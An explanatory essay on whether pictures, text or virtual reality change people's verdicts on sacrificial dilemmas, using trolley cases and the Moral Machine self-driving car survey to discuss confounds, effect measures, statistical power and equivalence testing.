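# Pictures or text: does the format of a moral dilemma change people's verdicts, and what follows for surveys of machine ethics?

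## Trolley problems, and the formats in which surveys show them

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which saving some people means harming others. Philosophers devised the best-known examples, the trolley problems, to test moral principles, and psychologists later turned them into questionnaires. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used such dilemmas to ask the public how machines, especially self-driving cars, should act when a death is unavoidable. These surveys differ in format, meaning how they present a dilemma to respondents. Some use pictures, some use text, and some place the respondent in a virtual street.

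Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, describe a typical driving case in prose. Two women and a child are crossing a road, and a self-driving car is approaching too fast to stop. It will kill the child if it stays on course and the two women if it swerves. The Moral Machine, an online survey also discussed in the chapter, shows such cases as flat pictures. A visitor might see a car and a row of icons on a pedestrian crossing, with one small figure in the car's path and two adult women to the side, and would then pick one of the two outcomes.

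The two versions involve the same deaths and the same options for the car, which suggests that they should get the same answer. But they do not give respondents quite the same information. A reader of the paragraph learns that the car cannot stop, while a viewer of the picture has to assume it or find it in a caption. The viewer can also see where the pedestrians stand and what they look like. Respondents could react to any of that, or just to seeing a child instead of reading the word. This raises the questions of whether format changes people's verdicts and, if it does, what the people who run a survey should do about it.

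### The switch and footbridge cases

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared this case with that of a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought most people would find that appalling, although it also exchanges one life for five.

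The versions psychologists use most come from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the switch case, the trolley's driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track and can save the five only by pushing off a very heavy man, whose body would stop the trolley. Thomson thought that the bystander may throw the switch, but everyone she asked said that pushing the man would not be permissible.

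Large surveys have found the same ordering but much less agreement. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had tried the classic trolley cases on the Moral Machine website. Averaged across countries, 81% favoured sacrificing the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. In the loop case, where the side track curves back towards the five and only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them, 72% favoured it. The order was the same in every country. The usual explanation, which Awad and colleagues repeat, is that the man on the footbridge dies as the means of saving the others, not as a side effect, and that killing him takes bodily force.

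The 51% may be high for the general public. Of the roughly 20,000 respondents who completed an optional questionnaire about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a separate study of 45 countries gave broadly similar results. The cases ranked in the same order everywhere, but the level of acceptance varied by country. A change of format could likewise raise or lower acceptance in every case without changing the order, and a researcher who looked only at the order would miss it.

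### Utilitarian and deontological verdicts

Psychologists label the answers with two terms from moral philosophy. A utilitarian verdict is that one should choose the option that harms fewer people, which in the trolley cases means throwing the switch or pushing the man. A deontological verdict is that one should not harm someone to save others. Utilitarianism is the theory that people should do whatever produces the most total welfare. Deontological theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would do more good.

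Some dilemmas don't set the two verdicts against each other. In the crossing dilemma, a car that stays on course kills one person instead of two and doesn't swerve into anybody, so both labels fit the choice to stay on course. The reason to swerve is that the one person is a child.

Calling a verdict utilitarian or deontological doesn't explain why someone gave it. Someone who would push the man may care a great deal about the five, or may mind killing less. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, use psychopathy as an example: people who score high on it tend to give more utilitarian verdicts, and it is hard to believe that they do so out of unusual concern for human welfare. A deontological verdict is also ambiguous, because in both trolley cases it requires doing nothing. Gawronski and Ng imagine a reversed footbridge case in which the man is about to fall in front of the trolley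 and a bystander could grab his arm, which would save him and doom the five. Someone who follows a norm of protecting the man will grab his arm, while someone who prefers not to intervene will do nothing in either footbridge case. They propose asking people about four versions of each dilemma, varying whether the act does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or demands it. From the pattern of answers, they estimate separately how much people respond to consequences, how much they respond to norms, and how much they prefer inaction regardless of either.

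There is also direct evidence on motives, though researchers disagree about it. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) gave 194 Americans four dilemmas of the footbridge type and questionnaires on personality and business ethics. People who gave more utilitarian verdicts tended to score higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29) and to take a more lenient view of misconduct such as padding an expense account (0.25). These correlations are modest and leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Across their studies, however, Kahane and colleagues found no association between utilitarian verdicts and views expressing impartial concern for others.

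Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, took the opposite side, partly based on philosophers' own judgments. Philosophers who identify as consequentialists, whose views are close to utilitarianism, endorse sacrifice more often than deontologists do. This is some evidence that endorsing sacrifice can express a belief in utilitarianism. But it does not follow that a lay person who endorses sacrifice is a utilitarian, and a post in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* calls that inference a non sequitur.

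The same caution applies to comparisons between formats. If pictures produce more utilitarian verdicts than text, respondents who saw the pictures may have given more weight to the number of lives at stake, felt less reluctant to kill, or become more willing to act in general. A researcher cannot tell which from the percentages alone.

### The range of formats

"Text" and "image" are both broad categories. The crossing dilemma could appear in any of the following ways, and this list is not complete.

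| Format | How the crossing dilemma might appear |
|---|---|
| Label | "Child" and "Two women", each with a box to tick |
| Sentence | One line explaining that a self-driving car must hit either a child or two women |
| Story | A paragraph about the road, the speed of the car and who will die |
| Icon | Simple symbols for a child and two women on a crossing |
| Drawing | An illustrated street with the car's two possible paths |
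| Photograph | Real people on a real crossing |
| Animation | A car that moves towards the pedestrians as the respondent watches |
| Virtual reality | A street that surrounds the respondent, who wears a headset |

Moral psychologists have mostly worked with text. In *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) assembled 2,941 photographs for research on moral judgment and compared them with four earlier sets of standard material, all written. Pictures are quicker to use, since a participant in a brain scanner can need more than half a minute for one written dilemma but only a few seconds for an image. Crone and colleagues also argue that reading the word "assault" is a very different experience from seeing a photograph or video of one, and even more different from being there. *Simulating Moral Actions* used a more immersive format, presenting trolley cases in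 virtual reality.

Written versions of a dilemma can also differ a good deal. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised 46 published dilemmas partly because word count, style of expression and the form of the question can all influence moral judgment. For example, two written versions of the switch case involve the same trade of one life for five but differ in the respondent's role and the question. Awad and colleagues described "a man in blue" standing by the track and asked what he should do. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, which reports experiments with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, the reader is at the wheel of the trolley and judges whether hitting the switch is morally right.

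Many studies mix formats. Thomson described the cases in prose but drew the tracks to show how the loop differs from the ordinary switch. Awad and colleagues showed two pictures side by side, one for each outcome, with a descriptive paragraph. Every respondent saw the same combination, so we can't tell from their 81% and 51% figures what the pictures contributed.

Dilemmas can be presented in many formats, and comparing two of them doesn't show how the others affect verdicts. If icons and one-line descriptions produce the same verdicts, that is weak evidence that full stories and virtual reality would too, since icons and one-line descriptions both leave out most of the scene.

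### Why surveys ask the public, and why they use imaginary cases

In an emergency, human drivers mostly react quickly and by feeling. With a self-driving car, as Paulo and colleagues explain, programmers can set the response to an unavoidable accident in advance, so somebody has to decide what it should be. Germany led the way with a comprehensive law on self-driving cars, but Paulo and colleagues describe the regulation of dilemmas as still ambiguous. The Moral Machine team argued that ethicists' recommendations would be "useless" if they strayed too far from what lay people think, and that policymakers should at least be aware of how moral preferences differ between countries. This argument about public acceptance gives governments a reason to find out what people think, but it leaves open whether the majority is right.

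Researchers cannot stage fatal crashes, so they ask people what should happen in imagined ones. The answers are stated preferences, as opposed to preferences inferred from behaviour. Researchers can also change one feature of an imagined case while keeping the rest the same.

Critics reply that the cases are too strange for the answers to mean much. In a trolley case, every outcome is certain by stipulation and details that would matter in life are irrelevant, but people formed their moral intuitions in a world where neither is true. Foot had already noticed the problem of certainty, remarking that in real life the man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and survive. Some dilemmas are less artificial than others, though. Gawronski and Ng use dilemmas that draw on real controversies, such as the 2014 argument over whether to bring an American doctor with Ebola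 home from Liberia.

Paulo and colleagues think the most promising defence of strange cases is that philosophers care more about the contrast between two similar cases than about the answer to either. If large populations accept diverting a trolley with a switch but reject pushing someone in front of it, the difference needs explaining, however unlikely runaway trolleys are. This defence is weaker for a survey meant to guide machines. A policymaker who reads that half the public would accept some sacrifice is relying on that proportion, which an artificial scenario or an unusual format could shift without changing the contrast. Even the contrast is reliable only when both cases are presented in the same format.

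### Dual-process theory

Several ideas about why format might matter start from dual-process theory, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues developed from work such as *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), a pair of brain-imaging studies. On this theory, moral judgment draws on both automatic emotional responses and slower, controlled reasoning. The thought of pushing a man to his death triggers immediate aversion, while working out that five lives outweigh one takes effort. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene attributes characteristically deontological judgments to the emotional responses and characteristically utilitarian ones to the controlled reasoning. *On the Wrong Track* points out that these are separate claims, and that evidence for one need not support the other. If both are right, a format that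 arouses more feeling about the person the act would kill, or that hurries the answer, should lower the share of utilitarian verdicts. One rival account, in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, holds that intuition can itself balance conflicting values. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene concedes that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but maintains, mainly on evidence from patients with brain lesions, that distinct processes produce the emotional and the rational response.

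## How to tell whether the format itself changed the verdict

A researcher can test a claim about format, such as the prediction from dual-process theory, by randomly assigning people to see the same dilemmas as text or as pictures and comparing their answers. This is difficult because the answers can differ in several ways, and two versions of a dilemma rarely differ only in format.

### Three ways in which answers can change

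A new format can change how often people choose one verdict overall, how much weight they give to an attribute, or how randomly they answer. An attribute is a feature that a survey varies between cases, such as the victims' age.

Suppose a self-driving car can stay on course or swerve into a single adult. The people in its path are either children or adults, and there are either two or five of them. The table shows invented results for text and three ways pictures might change those results.

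| | Share who want the car to swerve | Effect of children, not adults, in its path | Effect of five people, not two, in its path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Pictures make people readier to swerve | 70% | 30 points | 20 points |
| Pictures make age count for more | 60% | 50 points | 20 points |
| Pictures make half the respondents answer at random | 55% | 15 points | 10 points |

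If pictures make age count for more, support for swerving could rise from 75% to 85% when children are in the car's path and fall from 45% to 35% when adults are. Overall support would stay at 60%, so a researcher who compared only the overall figures would conclude that format made no difference, even though the answers had changed.

People who answer at random pull every share towards 50% and shrink the effects of all attributes in the same proportion, whereas a change in values can affect one attribute and leave the others alone. Researchers can also include a few cases with an obvious answer, as Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) did in *How does the method change what we measure?* by leaving one of the two lanes empty. If more people steer into the occupied lane in one format, that format is producing more errors.

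Conjoint surveys, which vary several attributes at once, usually report the weight of an attribute as an average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the others stay the same, averaged over all combinations of the others. Because the survey sets the attributes at random, researchers can estimate the AMCE by subtracting one choice rate from another. If every case sets a child against an adult, and respondents spare the child 85% of the time and the adult 15%, the AMCE of being a child is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. If respondents had no preference, it would be zero.

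To find out whether format changed the weight of an attribute, a researcher subtracts the AMCE in text from the AMCE in pictures and tests whether the result differs from zero. Such a difference is an interaction, meaning that the attribute's effect depends on the format. It isn't enough to report that age had a significant effect in text but not in pictures, because two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

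### What else can change along with the format

A confound is something that changes along with the format and could explain the difference in answers. The most common are the information given, the viewpoint, motion, the time allowed, the question, the answer options and the sample.

Information is hard to hold constant, partly because standard written dilemmas leave some of it out. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016), in *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, pointed out that the usual text of a trolley case describes only one of the two options. It states that if readers hit the switch, the lone workman will die and the five will live, but not that if they leave it alone, the five will die and the lone workman will live. Readers then judge whether hitting the switch is appropriate, yes or no. Kusev and colleagues wrote a fuller version that describes both options and has people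 choose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five to save one.

Each of 299 people read a single dilemma, in either the usual text or a fuller one. With the usual text, 43 of 160 people (27%) chose to save the five. With the fuller text, 116 of 139 (83%) did. The share rose from 10% to 77% when saving the five meant pushing a man, and from 45% to 90% when it meant operating a switch. Both versions were text, so rewording a dilemma can shift the answers by more than 50 percentage points without any change of format.

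Kusev and colleagues attribute the change to how accessible the consequences were, but the extra sentences may not explain all of it, because the question and the answer options changed too. The new options don't mention pushing anyone, and they describe doing nothing as sacrificing five people. The same problem can arise with pictures. Many picture surveys, including the Moral Machine, show both outcomes side by side, much as the fuller text does. A study that compared them with the usual yes-or-no text would change the information and the question as well as the format.

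The effect of extra information can also depend on the question. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, a French study from 2024, 334 psychology students answered questions about the footbridge case and two similar dilemmas. Half first read the full story, while the others saw only the questions, which mentioned the act and the five lives it would save. Reading the story made no difference to how appropriate the students thought the sacrifice was, but it raised their stated willingness to carry it out by about half a point on a six-point scale. In the story, the sacrifice was the only way to save the five, and students who read it found it somewhat more plausible that the sacrifice would work and that there was no better option.

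Adding a third group, who read a text describing everything the picture shows, can help separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the facts in it. If this group answers like the people who read the short text, the extra facts probably don't explain why the viewers answered differently. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used captions this way to test AI models, and the method would work equally well with people.

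A picture also has to show the scene from a particular viewpoint, while a paragraph can leave the reader's viewpoint open. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, tested how much this matters. In an online experiment, 368 people watched short animations of a car coming over a hill. The car could stay on course and endanger one to four pedestrians, or swerve and endanger a single pedestrian. Some watched from inside the car, some from a pedestrian's position and some from above.

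Averaged over all these cases, viewpoint had no significant effect on whether people preferred the car to swerve (p = 0.39, where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if viewpoint made no difference). But it did affect how people responded to the number of lives at risk (p < 0.0001), which an analysis of the average alone would have missed. With two pedestrians in the car's path, people who watched as pedestrians were less likely to prefer swerving than those who watched from the car or from above. In every group but one, support for swerving rose sharply when there were two people in the way instead of one. In the group who saw a human driver heading straight for them, it rose sharply only at three.

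The simplest way to hold viewpoint constant is to state it in the text and draw the picture from the same position. Kallioinen and colleagues also asked people which party they had identified with. Most of those who watched as a pedestrian or from the car named the party whose position they shared, which suggests the animations worked as intended.

When a study compares moving and still images, motion is rarely the only difference. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared drawings with animations that also had more colour, detail, depth and background. A fairer test of motion would compare a film with a still frame from the same film.

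Time is harder to equalise, because reading takes longer than looking. In the experiment by Kusev and colleagues, the groups spent an average of 22 to 36 seconds reading their dilemma and another 7 to 13 seconds answering. A limit of 30 seconds for the whole task would leave many readers no time to decide, while someone looking at a picture might have plenty. Researchers can avoid this by letting everyone take in the dilemma at their own pace and starting the time limit when the question appears. Instructions can also differ between formats. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* showed people the original Moral Machine pictures and told them to answer on gut instinct. Comparing those answers with a text survey that encouraged careful thought would confuse the effect of the format with the effect of the instructions.

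The question may be whether an act is acceptable, whether the respondent would do it, or what a car should do. *Virtual Morality* tested the first two wordings in the footbridge case. Of the people who read the case, 10% found pushing the man acceptable and 10% said they would push him, while 63% of those in virtual reality pushed him. The choice between these two wordings therefore doesn't explain the gap between reading and virtual reality. The tasks still differed, though, because people in virtual reality acted and readers only answered a question.

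Answer options can hide a change in verdicts or create one. A forced choice makes people who would treat both sides alike pick one. If the text version offers a "no preference" option and the picture version doesn't, the results will differ even if people's views are the same. Asking how confident people are can reveal more than the choice alone. In a virtual-reality experiment, Kallioinen and colleagues had people choose between endangering a group that included children and endangering a larger group of adults. Viewpoint didn't significantly affect the choice. But among those who chose to endanger the adults, confidence averaged 36 out of 100 from an observer's viewpoint and between 55 and 59 from a pedestrian's.

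Finally, the two groups may contain different kinds of people. Random assignment deals with this within one study, but two published surveys may each have attracted a different public. Random groups can also become unequal later if more people drop out of one than the other. This is a particular risk with virtual reality, which makes some people feel sick. Kallioinen and colleagues excluded anyone prone to motion sickness from their virtual-reality experiment, and a study comparing virtual reality with text would need to apply that rule to both groups.

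Some researchers show both formats to the same people. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* lists an experiment that did so with 40 participants. This design needs fewer people, but participants may remember their first answer and try to be consistent, which would make the effect of format look smaller than it is. Kallioinen and colleagues showed each person only one viewpoint for this reason.

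### Misread pictures

People may not be able to tell whether a small figure on a crossing is a child or a short adult, whereas the word "child" is hard to misread. This ambiguity can make people seem to care less about age in pictures even when their values haven't changed.

Suppose that a share g of respondents can't make out an attribute and so answer at random on it. Their choices show no effect of the attribute at all. The remaining share, 1 − g, show the true effect. The survey averages over everyone, which gives:

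observed effect = (1 − g) × true effect

Suppose a text survey finds an AMCE of 0.70 for being a child and a picture survey finds 0.40. Misreading the pictures could explain the whole gap, even if the pictures made people no less protective of children. In that case, 1 − g would be 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57, so g, the share of people who saw the pictures and couldn't tell the child from the adult, would be 0.43.

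A recognition test can settle whether that happened. The researcher shows people the same pictures, at the same size and for the same length of time, and asks which figure is the child. People who can't tell will still guess correctly half the time, so if g is 0.43, about 79% of answers should be correct. If 98% are correct, g is only 0.04, and misreading would lower the effect from 0.70 to 0.67, so the rest of the drop to 0.40 must have another cause. It is best to run the test on a separate group or after the dilemmas, because asking about age beforehand would draw attention to it.

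The formula assumes that people who misread a picture have the same values as everyone else, and that they guess. Consistent mistakes distort the result more. If a share r of respondents mistake the child for the adult and the adult for the child, their answers count in the wrong direction, and the observed effect is (1 − 2r) times the true one. If r were 21%, a true effect of 0.70 would appear as about 0.40.

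People who can't make out an attribute in the pictures may guess, which can shrink the attribute's effect on verdicts but can't enlarge or reverse it. So if an attribute matters more in pictures than in text, or works in the opposite direction, guessing doesn't explain the difference.

### How many people a comparison needs

Small studies often miss real differences. The chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two groups of equal size, each answering one yes-or-no question, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

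n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the share giving the verdict and d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When p is near 50%, the formula simplifies to 3.92 / d². Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 390 people per group, and detecting one of 5 points takes four times as many, about 1,570.

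Detecting an interaction takes even more people. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the effect of age differs by 10 points between text and pictures, and each person answers a single case. The study then has four groups, a child and an adult version in each format, and all four add uncertainty to the result. It needs about 3,140 people in total, compared with about 780 for a 10-point difference in the overall rate. Asking each person about many cases reduces that number, but not proportionally, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

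### When a study finds no difference

"No significant difference" means the data don't rule out a difference of zero, but they may not rule out a large one either. If 52 of 100 readers and 47 of 100 viewers give a utilitarian verdict, the 5-point difference isn't significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −9 to +19 points.

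The virtual-reality experiment by Kallioinen and colleagues had 184 participants, or about 46 for each of its four viewpoints. When about half of people choose each option, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 29 percentage points or more. Each person judged two versions of every scenario, which makes the comparison a little more sensitive. There was no significant effect of viewpoint on choices between children and adults, but with groups this small, that is weak evidence that viewpoint doesn't affect those choices.

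An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The researcher sets that margin in advance, say 5 points in either direction, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. With 1,570 people per group and an observed difference of 1 point, the interval runs from about −2 to +4, so the researcher can call the formats equivalent within that margin. With 100 people per group, the interval would be more than 20 points wide, too wide to fit within the margin whatever the observed difference. The researcher also has to justify the margin, because almost any two formats would count as equivalent if it were wide enough.

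A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If the data are six times as probable under "no difference" as under "some difference", the Bayes factor in favour of no difference is 6. By the convention that Sütfeld and colleagues follow, values above 3 count as evidence for no difference, values below one third count as evidence against it, and anything in between is inconclusive. This separates a study that found evidence of no effect from one that had too little data. However, the result depends on the effect sizes assumed under "some difference". If these are very large, a small but real effect can count as evidence for no difference.

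Researchers can also apply either method to the wrong quantity. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Bayes factor of 12.57 in favour of no overall effect of obeying traffic rules on moral ratings, although obeying them lowered the ratings in text and raised them in video.

### A checklist for reading a study of format

- Did the researchers assign people to formats at random, and did similar numbers drop out of each group?
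- Did both groups get the same facts, viewpoint, time, question and answer options? If not, which of these could explain the result?
- Could people recognise every attribute in the pictures, and did anyone test this?
- Do the authors report the effect of each attribute in each format, and test the difference between the two?
- If the effects are smaller in one format, did they all shrink by a similar proportion? That points to random answering.
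- How small a difference could a study of this size have detected?
- If the authors conclude that format made no difference, does the confidence interval exclude every difference large enough to matter?

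## How the Moral Machine turned pictures into measured preferences

The Moral Machine showed every respondent its driving dilemmas as pictures. A team led from the MIT Media Lab put it online in June 2016, and over the next 18 months people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million decisions on it. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used those decisions to measure nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old.

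The team did not randomly assign anyone to a text version, so the survey can't show directly whether pictures changed people's verdicts. But respondents could open a written description of each dilemma, and those on phones saw the pictures in a different layout. The team compared answers given with the description to those given without it, and answers from desktops to those from phones.

### What a respondent saw

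A session consisted of 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had suddenly failed. For each dilemma, the respondent saw two pictures side by side, one showing what would happen if the car stayed on course and the other what would happen if it swerved. The question was "What should the self-driving car do?", and the respondent clicked on the outcome they preferred.

The pictures were simple icons of people and animals on a fixed drawing of a road. A skull marked each character who would die. If a concrete barrier stood in the car's path, hitting it would kill the passengers. Some crossings had signals that showed whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. In one example from the article, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

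Each picture had a button below it labelled "see description". Clicking it opened a short text that explained the brake failure, the car's course and any signals, and listed the characters and what would happen to them. Respondents who never clicked had to work out from the icons alone that a figure was, say, a doctor or an executive. The team hid the text by default to give people less to take in.

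On a phone, the icons were smaller and only one of the two outcomes fitted on the screen, so respondents switched between them before choosing one.

The team used pictures for practical reasons. Awad (2017) explains in *Moral Machine*, a master's thesis written while the survey was running, that the site needed to go viral to collect enough data. It therefore had to be short, easy to start and visually engaging, and it ended by showing people how their choices compared with everyone else's. These are good reasons to expect many respondents, but they don't show that pictures reveal people's moral views more accurately than text does.

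The survey was also a forced choice. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) explains that options such as slowing down and stopping safely were left out so that nobody could avoid the hard decision. Respondents also couldn't say that the car should treat both groups alike, which later became a point of dispute.

### How the site generated the dilemmas

The site drew on 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session had two dilemmas about each of six attributes of the characters (species, number, age, social status, fitness and gender) and one dilemma that was completely random. In the other twelve, the software also varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, illegally or without any signals.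 This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

For an age dilemma, the software chose a number from one to five and drew that many pairs of characters. Each pair was a boy and a man, a man and an elderly man, a boy and an elderly man, or the female equivalent. The younger member of each pair went to one side and the older member to the other, so both sides had the same number of characters and the same mix of males and females.

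Awad and colleagues describe the age effect as a preference for the young over the elderly, but the "young" side could be all adults when the other side was elderly. The effect is an average over several age gaps, only some of which involve children.

For a dilemma about numbers, the software put the same characters on both sides and then added between one and four more to one side. For example, the car might have to kill either one man or a man and two girls. Because the larger group always included a match for everyone in the smaller one, respondents never had to weigh numbers against age in these dilemmas. Each session also had one completely random dilemma, and the choice between a child and two women, described earlier, could come up only there.

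### From choices to AMCEs

Awad and colleagues estimated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each of the nine attributes. They treated each dilemma as two observations, one for each group, and recorded whether the respondent spared that group. Respondents spared younger groups more often than older ones, and the difference between the two rates, 0.49, is the AMCE for age.

They estimated this difference with a linear regression, which let them make two adjustments. Dilemmas without crossing signals came up more often than dilemmas with them, so they weighted the observations to keep the more common dilemmas from dominating the average. When they calculated the margin of error, they also accounted for how answers from the same person tend to be similar.

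Passengers can't cross a road illegally, so the team compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without signals. They measured the effect of obeying the law only in dilemmas where one group of pedestrians was crossing legally and the other illegally.

An AMCE is easier to understand as a percentage. If the two levels of an attribute always face each other, every choice that spares one side kills the other. When a share p of choices spares the favoured side, 1 − p spares the other side, and the AMCE is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Rearranging this gives:

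p = (1 + AMCE) / 2

For age, p is (1 + 0.49) / 2, so respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. For inaction, the AMCE was 0.06, so they kept the car on course 53% of the time. These percentages are shares of choices and don't measure how many people hold a view. The figure for age would be the same whether three-quarters of people always spared the young or everyone did so three-quarters of the time.

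The formula doesn't work when the two levels don't always face each other. Many conjoint surveys set the attributes of each side independently, so about half of their age dilemmas would have the same age on both sides. Age can't affect the choice in those dilemmas, and the AMCE would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25 even if people's views were the same. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides to their own survey, but left them out of the main results because including them in equal numbers would have halved the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender. Anyone comparing the Moral Machine's AMCEs with those of a text survey therefore has to check how each survey paired its cases, because a difference in design could look like an effect of format.

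### The nine preferences

The table lists the preferences from strongest to weakest.

| Preference | What the dilemmas compared |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Equal numbers of people and of dogs or cats |
| More characters over fewer | A group and the same group with one to four more |
| Younger over older | Children, adults and elderly people, matched by gender |
| Lawful over unlawful | Pedestrians crossing legally and illegally |
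| Higher status over lower | Executives and homeless people |
| Fit over large | Athletes, ordinary adults and large people, matched by gender |
| Females over males | The same types of character, female and male |
| Pedestrians over passengers | People on the crossing and people in the car |
| Staying on course over swerving | All the dilemmas |

Awad and colleagues give exact AMCEs only for age and inaction. These mean that respondents spared younger characters 74.5% of the time and favored inaction 53% of the time. The other preferences appear only as bars in a chart, ordered by size. The bars for sparing humans and larger groups are longer than the bar for age, so respondents spared them more than 74.5% of the time. The remaining five bars fall between age and inaction, so their shares were between 53% and 74.5%.

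In most dilemmas the victims differed in age, number or some other way, and many respondents probably decided on that basis. The small effect of inaction therefore doesn't mean that people would be almost evenly split if the only difference between the outcomes were whether the car stayed on course or swerved. Awad and colleagues expected the effect to grow if more dilemmas had similar groups on both sides.

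They also estimated how replacing an adult with another character changed the chance of being spared. A girl on her own was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than a lone adult, and a cat was 16 points less likely. Respondents spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and they spared the criminal less often than the dog. These figures come from the completely random dilemmas, in which a single character could face a group of up to five of any kind. That helps explain why the effect of being a girl is only 15 points when the effect of age is 49 points. It also means that the conversion formula doesn't apply to these figures.

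These preferences ran in the same direction in most countries but varied in strength. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in one made up largely of Latin American countries. Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences could be "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics, even if policymakers rejected them. One of the three, the preference for the young, conflicted with a German ethics commission's 2017 proposal to prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age.

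The margins of error are tiny. For age, the standard error is 0.0008, so the 95% confidence interval extends about a tenth of a percentage point either side of 74.5%. But these margins account only for random variation in the answers. If the icons made people pay more or less attention to age, collecting tens of millions more answers to the same icons wouldn't reveal it.

### Answers with and without the written description

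To check whether people had understood the icons, the team compared the answers people gave after opening the description with those they gave without it. All nine preferences pointed in the same direction in both sets, and their order was the same with one exception. The effects were larger when people had seen the description. Awad and colleagues show this comparison in a chart without the values, so anyone who wants the exact differences would have to calculate them from the public data.

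The Moral Machine article concludes that visual ambiguity did not lead to overestimated effects. The supplement describes the published effects as "possibly underestimated". The reasoning is that some people couldn't tell who the characters were and had to guess, which shrinks the measured effects. If the description cleared up this confusion, the larger effects would be closer to people's real preferences.

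This is plausible, but respondents decided for themselves whether to click for the description, and those who did may differ from those who didn't, for example by being more careful. Suppose everyone can read the icons perfectly and the AMCE of age is 0.60 among people who answer seriously. If 5% of those who click and 20% of those who don't are choosing at random, the estimated AMCE will be 0.57 with the description and 0.48 without it, even though reading the description didn't change anyone's choices.

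Differences between people could also make misreading look like a bigger problem than it was. Perhaps people clicked for a description mainly when an icon puzzled them, and most of those who didn't click had already understood the picture. Answers given without a description would then need little correction, and the published effects would be about right.

Comparing each person's answers with and without the description would remove some of these differences, but not all, since a careful person is likely to be careful throughout. People might click for the description on the dilemmas they find hardest or most interesting, and they may have answered those differently anyway.

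Alternatively, the description may have changed what people thought about. Someone looking at two icons might see just two people. The description calls one an executive and the other a homeless person, which may suggest that status is supposed to matter. If so, the larger effects would partly reflect the wording, and we would have no reason to consider them more accurate than the smaller ones.

Comparing attributes partly tests whether misread icons explain the difference between pictures and text. Hardly anyone would mistake a dog for a person or fail to notice that one group is larger, so clearing up misread icons should barely change the effects of species and number. It should change the effects of status more, and those of legality, which depended on noticing a signal. If the effects of species and number also grew a lot, misreading couldn't be the whole explanation. However, the test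 can't easily separate misreading from the effect of naming an attribute, because status is both hard to recognise in an icon and easy to ignore until someone mentions it.

The best solution would have been to show the description automatically to a random group of visitors and remove the button for everyone else. Any difference between the two groups' answers would have been an effect of the description. This test would have needed only a small share of the site's 2.3 million users, since even 1% of them would have made a group of 23,000, easily enough to detect a small difference.

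Random assignment alone wouldn't show why the description had an effect. To find out, the team could have tested whether people recognized the characters. If people answered correctly 96% of the time when asked to tell an executive from a homeless person, misreading the pictures could explain only about a 9% increase in the effect of status. A larger increase would need another explanation, such as the effect of naming the attribute. Another group could have read a description of the brake failure and the car's course without a list of the characters, which would show whether the facts about the accident made a difference on their own.

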